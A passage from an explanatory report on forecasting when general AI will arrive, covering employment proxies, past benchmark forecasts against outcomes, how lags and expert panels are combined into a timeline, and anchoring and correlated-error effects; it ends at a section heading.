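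Employment forecasts also depend on customers' preferences. Teachers score high on exposure to AI, but the Hub's forecasters expect only a mild decline in teaching jobs because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Their forecast would therefore be the same whether AI could teach a class in 2028 or 2034.

New demand can hide automation completely, as with the translation agency. People may also lose their jobs to AI but still count as part of the labor force because they are looking for other work.

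Laws can change employment figures as much as AI does. Karger and colleagues asked economists about a basic income of $1,000 a month for every adult. The median economist expected it to lower labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points, which is almost as large as the difference between the forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. A law that required a human to sign off on certain work could instead preserve jobs that machines were able to do.

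Economists expect the labor force participation rate to fall from 62.6% to 59.2% by 2050 even if AI progresses slowly, mostly because the population is aging and more people will be retired. Karger and colleagues therefore attribute only about half of the decline in the rapid-progress scenario to AI.

The business cycle also complicates the interpretation of employment data. Chivers (2026), in *Expert survey sees higher GDP growth, job losses from AI*, cites a report that many economists blame rising graduate unemployment on high interest rates and think companies claim AI layoffs to cover for mismanagement. Small effects of AI would be impossible to distinguish from cyclical changes in unemployment. In the modest scenario that Korinek and colleagues modeled at Anthropic, AI raises unemployment by only a tenth of a percentage point by 2030.

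### One employment figure, two dates

A hypothetical country has 100,000 customer service agents in 2025. In one scenario AI can do the whole job by 2027, and in another it can't until 2034.

| | Capable AI in 2027 | Capable AI in 2034 |
|---|---|---|
| Customer calls in 2030, compared with 2025 | +12.5% | −5.5% |
| Calls handled entirely by AI in 2030 | 20% | 0% |
| Calls handled per agent, compared with 2025 | no change | +5% |
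| Agents employed in 2030 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

In the first future, most companies are still tied to old contracts or nervous about mistakes, so AI handles only a fifth of the calls. Service has also become cheaper and faster, so customers call more often. In the second, AI only drafts replies for the agents, but a recession has reduced the number of calls. A forecaster who had predicted a 10% fall in employment would score perfectly in both cases, so we couldn't use the result to tell which date was right.

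Other statistics could distinguish the two futures. Calls per employed agent, including calls that AI handles, rise by 25% in the first future and 5% in the second. The Hub's question on productivity across the whole economy has a median forecast of 15% growth between 2025 and 2030. A productivity boom concentrated in work that AI had recently learned to do would be decent evidence of capability, especially if employment in that work also fell while the economy was growing. The absence of a boom would be much weaker evidence against capability, since slow adoption could explain it just as well.

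The most useful number for a timeline in Karger and colleagues' survey is the 14% chance that economists give to the rapid scenario by 2030. It is a direct forecast of capability, though it uses a different standard from Metaculus' strong question. The participation forecasts add almost no further evidence about timelines.

### Why the questions are still worth asking

Employment questions resolve on schedule. The first, for 2027, will test the accuracy of the Hub's forecasters long before anyone settles the debate about general AI. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to compare its survey with events to see whether AI experts or economists predicted the economy of 2030 more accurately. This would be useful feedback on their economic judgment, but a correct employment forecast can come from mistaken beliefs about AI.

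Employment questions are also hard to redefine. AI companies can argue about what counts as AGI, but they have no influence over how the BLS counts nurses. Employment questions also don't require a laboratory to run an unusual test and publish the result, as the weak AGI question does. The BLS advises caution when using its occupation counts to measure trends, and changes to its categories could still cause disputes, but these problems are small compared with those of the AGI questions.

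Many policies also deal with employment itself. A government that runs a retraining program needs to know how many bookkeepers have lost their jobs, but it can help them without establishing whether AI or a recession was responsible. For similar reasons, Sarma and colleagues recommend tying decisions to observable events, and they note that workforce policy can respond to job losses as they appear.

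Planners can't wait for the employment figures before deciding on other policies. Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should revise their longer timelines if AI completes software projects that take several weeks, or automates more than half of AI research. Either could happen inside a few companies, with no visible effect on employment.

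## How past forecasts of AI progress turned out

The first employment questions won't resolve until 2027, but many forecasts of what AI can do have already come due. Most of them concern scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. The table draws on four sets of forecasts:

- a contest that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, commissioned in 2021 from the forecasting platform Hypermind
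- the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament
- a survey about 2025 by the website AI Digest
- the LEAP panel

Where the forecast is a chance, it is the probability that the group gave to the result that occurred.

| Question | Forecasters | Forecast | Outcome | The forecast was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics), June 2022 | Hypermind | 12.7% | 50.3% | Too low |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), June 2022 | Hypermind | 57.1% | 67.5% | Too low |
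| Something Something v2 (recognizing actions in videos), June 2022 | Hypermind | 73.0% | 75.3% | Slightly too low |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool AI), June 2022 | Hypermind | 70.4% | 66.6% | Too high |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Hypermind | 72.5% | 86.4% | Too low |
| MATH, 2024 | Superforecasters / experts | 9.3% / 21.4% chance | Happened | Too low |
| MMLU, 2024 | Superforecasters / experts | 7.2% / 25% chance | Happened | Too low |
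| QuALITY (questions about long texts), 2024 | Superforecasters / experts | 20.1% / 43.5% chance | Happened | Too low |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, 2025 | Superforecasters / experts | 2.3% / 8.6% chance | Happened | Too low |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where 1 is an expert's solution), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
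| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (computer security contests), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs), end of 2025 | AI Digest | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OpenAI rates a model "High" risk for chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, 2025 | AI Digest | 30% chance | Happened | Too low |
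| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | AI Digest | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans who name technology as the country's top problem, end of 2025 | AI Digest | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |
| LiveCodeBench Pro Hard (the hardest contest programming problems), 2026 | LEAP experts | 14% | 33% so far | Too low |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | LEAP experts | 3.4 hours | 3.1 hours in May | Still open |

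Of the 18 forecasts that can be judged, 13 were too low, three were too high and two were about right. Several of the misses have the same cause, so the evidence that forecasts tend to be too low is weaker than the count suggests.

### A jump on the last day

Steinhardt's contest offered $5,000 in prizes for each benchmark, and 60 to 70 people took part. They predicted the best published score on 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. When they started in August 2021, the best AI solved 6.9% of the problems in MATH. They expected this to rise to 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025, which Steinhardt found surprisingly fast. The best AI reached 50.3% by June 2022.

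The contest's small prizes (about $20 per person per question) and Hypermind's limit on how much uncertainty people could express probably don't fully explain the forecasting errors. Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group about $2,500 to forecast the MATH score in 2026, with no such limit. The score in June 2022 was already near the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

The paper with the 50.3% result came out on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If it had come out a day later, the official score would have been about 7%, and the forecast of 12.7% would have counted as too high. Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) discuss the opposite case in *Forecasting AI Progress*, where an event just misses its deadline and a good forecast gets a bad score. They prefer forecasts that give a probability for every date. Hypermind's forecast for MATH was clearly too slow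 when judged over all four years, and a one-day delay in the paper would not have changed that.

Some forecasters did better in the second round. *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compares several groups' forecasts for June 2023, when the best scores were 69.6% on MATH and 86.4% on MMLU. Those results fell at the 41st and 66th percentiles of Steinhardt's own forecasts, and Metaculus did slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters were far off on MMLU again. Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd made their forecasts in July 2022, just after the jump on MATH, which must have helped. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament at first gave only a 5% chance that MATH scores would pass 55% by 2024, but they raised their forecasts after learning of the jump.

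Forecasters who have seen unpublished benchmark scores also have an advantage over those who haven't. One contestant commented on Steinhardt's post that he had skipped the MMLU question because he had known GPT-4's score for months.

### Gold at 2%

In July 2025, AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, the superforecasters in its 2022 tournament had given this a 2.3% chance and the experts 8.6%. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, a 2022 exchange between the AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky, Yudkowsky put the chance of gold by 2025 at 16%. Christiano gave a 4% chance to a stronger claim, that AI would solve the hardest problem, which neither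 system did.

The Olympiad's graders marked Google's answers, while former medalists hired by OpenAI marked OpenAI's. Neither result would have resolved Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021), which requires a system that anyone can download.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate across those 38. On the four AI questions in the table, the experts did better, assigning the actual results an average probability of 24.6%, compared with 9.7% for the superforecasters. Neither group was generally skeptical about technology. Both expected green hydrogen to cost much less in 2024 than it did, with median forecasts of $4.50 and $3.50 per kilogram, compared with an actual cost of $7.50.

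Individual forecasters did no better than two simple algorithms, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but it still didn't beat the algorithm that extends the trend. However, the comparison covers all 38 questions, and the Forecasting Research Institute says the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. Assuming no change would have produced very inaccurate forecasts for the MATH benchmark.

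### When enthusiasts forecast

AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025 from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025, mostly its own readers and followers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the final results. Half the respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, much earlier than the researchers in the AI Impacts surveys. (Their question covered only cognitive tasks, in AI Digest's (2025) wording, which makes an early date easier to defend.)

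Their medians for benchmarks were much closer than those of the earlier groups, but the near-perfect forecast for FrontierMath was partly luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, raising the best score from 2% to about 24%. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that this already exceeded the median forecast for the end of 2025 among people who had answered before the announcement. For the overall median to be 40%, at least half of the later respondents must have answered 40% or more. The accurate median therefore combines early forecasts that were generally far too low with later ones that may well have been too high.

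SWE-bench Verified is the clearest case of forecasters expecting too much from AI. Some reasoned that companies were training their models specifically to do well on it, and that scores tend to rise quickly once they reach the middle of the range. Epoch AI found these arguments sensible and was puzzled that the score stopped at 80.9%. It doubted that faulty problems were the cause, because estimates at the time put them at 5 to 10% of the benchmark. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the 500 problems and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject correct solutions. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84%. The forecasts may therefore have been too high because of faulty tests, even if the forecasters judged AI's abilities correctly.

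Two of the forecasts that were too low started from outdated figures. AI Digest told respondents that the best score on Cybench was 35%, not knowing that a US government institute had already measured 45%. The median forecast of 62% implies that the odds of success would triple. Tripling the odds from 45% gives about 71%, which would have reduced the error from 20 points to 11. The survey also gave the companies' total revenue as $4.7 billion, although they were earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, and tripling the correct figure gives $19.2 billion. The companies reached $30.4 billion, so the outdated figure explains only a small part of that error.

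Even the better forecasters made mistakes in both directions. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue.

AI Digest's medians may have been closer to the outcomes than those of 2021 and 2022 because different people made the forecasts. Its respondents follow AI closely and expected fast progress, while the tournament's superforecasters were generalists. Forecasters may also have learned from earlier surprises. To distinguish between these explanations, the same people would have to answer similar questions over several years.

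### An early reading for 2026

LEAP's panel is closer to the 2022 tournament's in its mix of experts and superforecasters, and its forecasts for 2026 again look low. The median expert expected the best AI to solve 14% of the problems in LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, but a later result was 33%.

LEAP also asked about METR's 80% time horizon, which is the length of software task that AI completes 80% of the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April 2026. The median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, METR published a figure on 8 May, while the survey was still open, of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. More than four-fifths of the rise that experts expected by the end of the year had happened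 in 18 days. As with Cybench, the starting figure was probably out of date, since the model must have existed for some time before METR published its result.

The same experts gave a 50% chance that the horizon would reach eight hours by 2030. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026 means doubling about every seven months. Reaching eight hours from there takes only one and a quarter more doublings, so if that happens in 2030, each doubling will take more than two years. The experts may have expected such a slowdown, or they may have answered the two questions without comparing them.

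### Who decides that a milestone has arrived

The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers to date several dozen specific tasks, and some of those dates have passed. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the milestones from the 2016 survey in 2023. This sample combines some of its verdicts with later evidence:

| Milestone and survey | 50% date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a good grade (2016) | 2026 | Early: chatbots could do this by 2023 |
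| Fine-tune an open-source language model without help (2023) | 2028 or sooner | Probably early |
| Sort unfamiliar objects into classes (2016) | Mid-2020 | About on time, in 2021 |
| Provide telephone banking as well as a person (2016) | 2022 | Late: not met when Asterisk graded it |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur (2016) | 2023 | Disputed |

The Asterisk author marked translation as not yet achieved. Many people who used chatbots or translation software in 2023 would have disagreed, at least for widely spoken languages, and either answer is defensible depending on the languages and texts. The author calls the grading "hard and subjective", and nobody at AI Impacts or elsewhere is responsible for issuing an official verdict.

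The definition of "feasible" also makes milestones harder to judge. Grace and colleagues told respondents that a task counts as feasible if one of the best-funded laboratories could make AI do it within a year "if they chose to", so a milestone can be met without anyone demonstrating it. For example, one of the seven RE-Bench tasks is to fine-tune the old language model GPT-2, and by the end of 2025 AI averaged 1.13 on the five tasks tested, above the expert's reference solution. A laboratory with AI this capable could very likely meet the fine-tuning milestone too, but that is an inference rather than a test result.

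Expert judges with written rules also have to improvise when a question's terms become outdated. After OpenAI replaced its system of risk ratings in April 2025, Binksmith and colleagues announced that AI Digest's question about chemical, biological and nuclear risks would resolve as ambiguous. The final results count it as a yes, because a later model, GPT-5.2, seemed to meet the old definition. Under the first ruling, the question would not count as a miss for the forecasters.

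Researchers' later answers suggest that they were often too optimistic in 2016. Of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts asked about that year, respondents in 2022 and 2023 gave later dates for 15. On benchmarks such as MATH and MMLU, by contrast, forecasters tended to be too pessimistic. The survey method may explain part of the shift to later dates, because AI Impacts kept asking about tasks that AI had arguably already mastered, and a forecast curve that starts at the survey date can't put a milestone in the past.

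### Counting the same surprise twice

The thirteen forecasts that were too low are related, so they are weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate AI than thirteen independent forecasts would be. When general-purpose language models improve faster than expected, scores go up on nearly everything that involves reading, reasoning or programming. GPT-4 set the MMLU record of June 2023, and a version of it with further training set the MATH record. Both benchmarks appear again in the 2022 tournament. Epoch AI notes that scores on AI Digest's five benchmarks tend to rise together.

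Superforecasters gave the four results on the tournament's AI questions chances of 9.3%, 7.2%, 20.1% and 2.3%. If the results were independent, the chance of all four would be the product, about 1 in 32,000, and the superforecasters' view of AI would look hopeless. If all four depended on the same thing, such as whether language models would keep improving rapidly, the chance could be as high as the smallest of the four, 2.3%, or about 1 in 43. That still counts against the superforecasters, but people who make many forecasts will sometimes see events that unlikely.

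However, a July 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions on Metaculus found weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters had expected *faster* progress than occurred (cited in Prieto, 2023, *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*). The jump in performance on the MATH benchmark came less than a year later.

The choice of benchmarks may partly explain why forecasters seem to underestimate AI progress. Researchers publish a new benchmark when existing AI does badly on it, and if it becomes popular, companies work on improving their scores. Several of AI Digest's respondents expected this to happen with SWE-bench Verified. In Steinhardt's 2022 round, AI fell short of the forecasts only on the benchmark that used CIFAR-10 pictures altered to deceive it, and resisting such deception was much less of a selling point.

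Past forecasts give some reason to distrust generalist panels when they predict benchmark scores a year or two ahead, but they don't show a fixed amount by which to correct the panels' predictions. A forecaster who had learned from 2022 to expect scores much higher than the consensus would have done worse than AI Digest's median forecast on FrontierMath, RE-Bench and SWE-bench Verified.

### Calibration, and dates twenty years away

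Forecasters are calibrated if their probabilities match how often things happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them occur, and about 90% of results fall inside her 90% intervals. Calibration alone doesn't make a forecast useful. Someone who predicts the same chance of rain every day, based on the yearly average, will be calibrated, but her forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet.

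Checking calibration requires many forecasts. In the first year of Steinhardt's contest, two of the four results fell outside the forecasters' 90% intervals. A perfectly calibrated group would do at least that badly about 5% of the time if the questions were independent, and more often if they were related. Steinhardt's own forecasts did well the next year, but he notes that they covered only two questions.

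General AI will arrive only once under any given definition, so forecasters can't build a track record of predicting it 20 years ahead. Using their short-range accuracy to decide whose long-range dates to trust hasn't worked so far. In AI Digest's survey, respondents who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 were about as accurate about 2025 as those who expected it later. Those who expected it later did slightly better, but the difference could be chance. In the 2022 tournament, short-run accuracy had almost no correlation with forecasters' views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Those views aren't AI timelines, but the comparison is a similar test of whether good short-range forecasters agree about the distant future.

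One reason is that forecasters who agree about future benchmark scores can still disagree about what those scores imply for AGI. Epoch AI gives the example of Eli Lifland, a forecaster whose median for AGI was around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued that it is decades away. Erdil thinks high scores are weaker evidence that AGI is close, but he doesn't necessarily expect slower progress on benchmarks. If both predict the same score for next year, the actual score won't be evidence for one timeline over the other.

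Researchers surveyed in 2019 also expected one milestone much sooner than before, without expecting human-level AI sooner. In the survey by Zhang and colleagues, the forecast for an AI-written bestseller was 2034, compared with 2059 in the 2016 survey, but the forecast for human-level AI barely changed, from 2058 to 2060. Among 49 researchers who took both surveys, the forecast for high-level machine intelligence moved later, from 2062 to 2076, though in so small a group this could be chance.

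More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030, including whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Hadshar and the institute report that superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the five AI experts gave it 9%. The result will favor the experts by nine to one if he has affirmed it, but will favor the superforecasters by only 99 to 91 if he hasn't. If he hasn't, both groups could keep their very different views of 2050.

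The older predictions that Armstrong and Sotala collected, many of which put AI 16 to 25 years away, are the nearest thing to a record of long-range forecasts. The failed ones are a good reason to be wary of anyone who says "twenty years", but the study couldn't identify an accurate forecaster. General AI hadn't arrived by 2012, so every prediction whose date had passed was wrong, and the date of any correct prediction was still in the future. Counting 16 to 25 years from 2012 gives 2028 to 2037, a range that includes the latest median for Metaculus' strong question. If general AI does arrive in those years, the typical prediction from 2012 will have been right, although people had wrongly predicted the same interval for decades.

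## Turning anchors into a timeline, and the errors this adds

A forecaster has to build a timeline for general AI from anchors that measure something else. She states the target capability, chooses proxies for it, estimates the lag between each proxy and the target, weights the anchors, and checks the result. People who quote a Metaculus median as the date of AGI skip estimating the lag, which can easily change the date by several years.

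### From a proxy to the target

To define the target, the forecaster has to decide which work AI must be able to do, how much of it, how well and how cheaply, and whether anyone must be using AI to do it. Suppose she chooses AI that could do any office job as well and as cheaply as an experienced employee, and uses a question like those on Metaculus as her proxy.

She should first remove any probability on dates that have passed. In October 2026, about a quarter of the probability on the weak AGI question was there. If she is sure that no existing system qualifies, she should drop that quarter and scale up the rest to total 100%. The chance of weak AGI by September 2027 then falls from 50% to 33% (25 ÷ 75).

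Next she needs a probability for each possible lag. The chance of reaching the target by year t is then

P(target by t) = Σ P(proxy resolves at s) × P(lag ≤ t − s)

where the sum runs over every date s up to t. In an invented example, the proxy hasn't been met yet, and the forecaster gives it the chances in the second column below. She thinks the target will follow after 0, 4 or 12 years, with probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3.

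| By the end of | Proxy met | Target reached |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 40% | 12% |
| 2032 | 65% | 36% |
| 2036 | 77% | 49% |
| 2040 | 85% | 68% |

The target arrives by 2032 if the proxy is met by 2032 and there is no lag (65% × 0.3), or if the proxy is met by 2028 and the lag is four years (40% × 0.4). These add up to 35.5%. By 2040, the target could also have arrived after a 12-year lag if the proxy was met by 2028, so the probability is 85% × 0.3 + 77% × 0.4 + 40% × 0.3, or 68.3%.

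The proxy's median is in 2030 and the target's is in 2037, about seven years later, although the median lag is four years and the average is 5.2. Adding four years to the proxy's median would give 2034, when the chance of having reached the target is only 41%. That date is too early because the proxy's cumulative probability rises more slowly after 2032.

Changing only the lags changes the forecast a great deal:

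| Chance of a lag of 0, 4 and 12 years | By 2032 | By 2036 | By 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 51% | 66% | 78% |
| 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 | 36% | 49% | 68% |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 25% | 35% | 60% |

The median is 2032 in the top row and 2039 in the bottom one, with exactly the same forecast for the proxy.

### Where the lag comes from

There is very little evidence about the lag. Metaculus forecasters expected AGI 1.3 years after a silver-medal Turing test, but the 2022 superforecasters seem to have expected decades between their four tests and AI that could replace human workers.

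Models of AI progress also differ on this. Sarma and colleagues describe one by the researcher Tom Davidson, in which AI that speeds up research a little helps build AI that speeds it up more. Under many assumptions, AI goes from slightly accelerating research to fully replacing researchers within a few years. Others expect shortages of hardware, data or theoretical insight to slow this down, and think superintelligence could be a decade or more away even after AI fully automates research. A forecaster who leans towards Davidson's view should favor the top row of the table.

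The lag also depends on the proxy. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a 2025 review for the career advice charity 80,000 Hours, Benjamin Todd argues that the strong Metaculus question is too strict about robotics and too lenient about everything else, since it doesn't test for long projects or new scientific insights.

The lag may be longer if the proxy is met early. A system that passes in 2027 might do so because its developers trained it for the tests, whereas one that passes in 2035 will come after eight more years of progress in other areas. Suppose the forecaster uses the bottom row's lags if the proxy is met by 2028 and the top row's if it is met later. Her estimate for 2032 is then 35%, almost the same as in the original example, but her estimate for 2040 rises from 68% to 78%.

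### When the target comes first

The formula so far assumes that the target never arrives before the proxy. But AI might do every office job before anyone has had it assemble a model car. To allow for this, the forecaster adds a term to the sum:

P(proxy unmet at t) × P(target already reached by t, given that the proxy is unmet)

The 0.3 for "no lag" now has to cover every case in which the target arrives with the proxy or before it. Suppose she thinks that if the proxy is still unmet in 2032, there is a 10% chance that the target has already been reached, and that the same chance for 2040 is 20%. This adds 35% × 0.1 = 3.5% to her total for 2032 and 15% × 0.2 = 3% to her total for 2040, raising them to 39% and 71%.

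The correction is small here because the proxy will probably be met fairly soon. It could be much larger for the weak AGI question, which may stay open because no laboratory tries to meet its *Montezuma's Revenge* requirement. In that case, a forecaster who left out the extra term would still be predicting weak AGI after it had arrived.

### How published reviews combine the anchors

Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from several methods fall in the 2030s, but they chose not to combine their sources into one date. They rate the evidence by how consistent and independent it is. They give a high rating to trends in computing power and investment and to the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates, and a low rating to specific dates.

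They group experts by their beliefs about AI instead of averaging all the forecasts. Experts who think that scaling up current methods will be enough expect AGI in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Those who think it will take new ideas expect it between the mid-2030s and the 2050s, or later. A third group doubts that the economy will change quickly even if AGI comes soon. Keeping these groups separate avoids misleading averages. If one expert says 2029 because scaling is enough and another says 2055 because it isn't, the average is 2042, which may be unlikely on both views.

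But the forecaster still has to decide how likely each view is, and the review finds no empirical basis for weighting AI researchers' knowledge of the technology against superforecasters' skill at forecasting. It recommends scoring both groups on questions that resolve within six to 24 months and using the scores as weights, but describes it as an open problem whether such weights would work for dates decades away.

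The review also shows how a synthesis can misstate survey definitions. One chapter compares the two AI Impacts dates but defines HLMI in Müller and Bostrom's wording, "most human professions", although AI Impacts asked about every task. The summary describes FAOL as requiring economic deployment, although AI Impacts told respondents to consider only feasibility. A reader could conclude that researchers expect 69 years between capability and deployment, when both questions were about capability.

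In January 2023, Epoch AI published a review that gave explicit weights to ten forecasts of general or "transformative" AI, which roughly means AI that changes the economy as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Eight of its staff rated how much they trusted each forecast. Five of the forecasts came from explicit models and five from people's overall judgment.

| Forecast | Weight | Chance by 2050 | Median |
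|---|---|---|---|
| **Models** | | | |
| Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" (computing power compared with brains and evolution) | 0.50 | 47% | 2052 |
| "Semi-informative priors" (how long AI research has gone without success) | 0.28 | 11% | After 2100 |
| Three other models | 0.22 | 8–25% | 2064 or later |
| All models combined | | 27% | 2089 |
| **Judgments** | | | |
| Samotsvety, a team of successful forecasters | 0.40 | 60% | 2043 |
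| Metaculus | 0.23 | 63% | 2039 |
| Cotra's personal forecast | 0.17 | 60% | 2040 |
| Holden Karnofsky, a grant-maker who writes about AI | 0.12 | 44% | 2060 |
| AI Impacts' 2022 survey | 0.08 | 40% | 2059 |
| All judgments combined | | 57% | 2045 |

The dates are old. According to Sarma and colleagues, putting newer data into models like Cotra's gives central estimates around 2030. But the exercise still shows how much the combined forecast depends on the weights given to each model. One employee gave Cotra's model 0.83 of the weight, and averaging the models with that person's weights gives about a 41% chance by 2050. Another employee gave it 0.14, and their weights give about 16%.

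Epoch AI warned that the combined dates were even more sensitive to the method of averaging. It took a plain weighted average of the models' probabilities, because each model rests on different assumptions and its weight can represent the chance that those assumptions are right. For the judgments, it used the geometric mean of the odds. Using that method for the models too would lower the chance by 2050 only from 29% to 24% (calculated from the rounded figures in the table), so the weights seem to matter more for that year.

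Averaging 2089 and 2045 would be a mistake. Epoch AI points out that the judgment-based forecasts may already take the models into account. Cotra's personal forecast does, since she made it by updating her own model, so averaging the two sets would count that model twice.

### Panels that answer different questions

In February 2026, attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting for leaders working on threats to humanity's survival, answered a survey about AGI. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Half of the answers fell between 2031 and 2036, and none was later than 2045. Among the 48 who also gave a year for a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

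| Panel | What AI must be able to do | 50% date |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | More than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than people | 2033 |
| Metaculus, strong question, February 2026 | Pass four tests, one of them with a robot | April 2033 |
| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | Beat a 90th-percentile professional at 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 if it happens before 2100, about 2057 overall |
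| AI Impacts, December 2024 | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than people | 2098 |

The safety leaders' question uses nearly the same wording as AI Impacts' question about occupations, including the instruction to think of feasibility rather than adoption. The main difference is that it says "more than 90%" instead of "all", yet the dates are 65 years apart. Gruetzemacher and colleagues found a 25-year difference between 90% and 99% of tasks, which suggests that the last tenth could explain a good part of the gap. The safety leaders were also asked about fixed probabilities, a format that in 2023 put HLMI seven years earlier than AI Impacts' combined date. If both effects were the same size for occupations and could be added together, they would account for 32 of the 65 years. The other 33 would come from the different respondents and the 14 months of AI progress between the surveys.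 This calculation is rough because both corrections come from questions about tasks.

The safety leaders' 2033 should be compared with 2057 rather than with the Forecasting Research Institute's 2050, because the 2050 date is conditional on AGI arriving this century and the 2033 date isn't.

**Respondents.** LEAP's date is 24 years later than the safety leaders' date, even though LEAP leaves out physical work, which should make its date earlier. One safety leader said the leaders' figures would drop by one to three years if the question covered only computer jobs. LEAP's higher standard must explain some of the gap, and the choice of respondents probably explains much of the rest. People who think AGI is far away are less likely to work in AI safety or attend a summit about it.

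The Forecasting Research Institute could measure how much of the gap between 2033 and 2057 comes from who was asked by putting the summit's question to a random half of its LEAP panel. If those experts also answered 2033, the different definitions would explain nearly all of the gap, and if they answered about 2057, the difference in respondents would explain nearly all of it.

### Why agreement may count for little

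The safety leaders and Metaculus gave nearly the same date in the same month. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately from different evidence, because people who work on AI safety read Metaculus, and many Metaculus forecasters read what AI safety researchers write. The summit's organizers also circulated essays by attendees, and one critic complained that they had recommended influential essays before polling people on the same subject. An organizer replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading them. The dispute was about spending priorities, but essays could also influence answers about dates.

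The forecasts in Epoch AI's review overlap in similar ways. Samotsvety's members earned their places partly through their results on Metaculus, and Karnofsky drew on several of the models. Sarma and colleagues say that the shift towards earlier dates is a stronger signal because it appears across independent methods, but also that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, which can lead to correlated errors. The methods don't seem fully independent, since an event such as ChatGPT's release could have moved surveys, forecasting sites and modelers' assumptions all at once.

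A standard formula shows how much this matters. If n equally accurate forecasts have errors with an average correlation of r, they are worth as much as

n ÷ [1 + (n − 1) × r]

independent ones. A correlation of 0 means that the forecasts miss for unrelated reasons, and a correlation of 1 means that they all miss together by the same amount.

| Correlation between errors | What five forecasts are worth |
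|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

At a correlation of 0.5, even a hundred forecasts are worth slightly less than two independent ones. Nobody can measure the correlation for AGI dates until AGI arrives, so the forecaster has to guess it from how much the groups overlap and what they read.

Overlapping anchors should each get less weight. Suppose that two forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 each give a 60% chance by 2035, and a third, equally accurate but unrelated forecast gives 20%. Equal weights produce 47%. The weights that minimize the expected error are about 26% for each overlapping forecast and 47% for the third, which produce 41%. If the first two were exact copies, each would get 25%. Weights should also fall as an anchor gets older, and as its proxy gets further from the target, because the lag is then harder to estimate.

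Deference can also hide disagreement. Suppose a forecaster gives 80% weight to a published median of 2033 and 20% to the date her own research suggests, and announces 2034. She seems to agree with the crowd, but her research must have pointed to 2038. Someone collecting forecasts would learn more by asking what date she would give if she had never seen the median.

### Numbers that people see first

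In Tversky and Kahneman's wheel-of-fortune experiment, subjects first said whether the percentage they were asked about was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. Paying them for accuracy didn't reduce the number's effect on their estimates, so a forecasting site probably can't remove anchoring bias just by scoring forecasts for accuracy.

Nobody seems to have run the equivalent experiment on AI timelines by showing a published median to a random half of the forecasters before they answer. The evidence on earlier questions and displayed figures is indirect. Researchers give much later dates for full automation when they have just named an occupation they expect to be among the last to be automated. AI Digest's respondents saw an outdated score for Cybench and then forecast too low. Anchoring bias would produce both results, but both have other explanations.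 The occupations question differs from the tasks question in more than its position, and it is sensible for forecasters to start from the best score they have been given.

Unlike the number on a wheel, a published median should pull a forecaster's estimate towards it, but it is hard to tell whether the estimate has moved too far. She can write down her own distribution before looking at anyone else's, then record how much she changes it and why. She can also work through the evidence twice, once starting from 2033 and once from 2098. If she ends up at 2036 and 2070, her estimates depend mostly on where she started.

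### Should the anchors lead?

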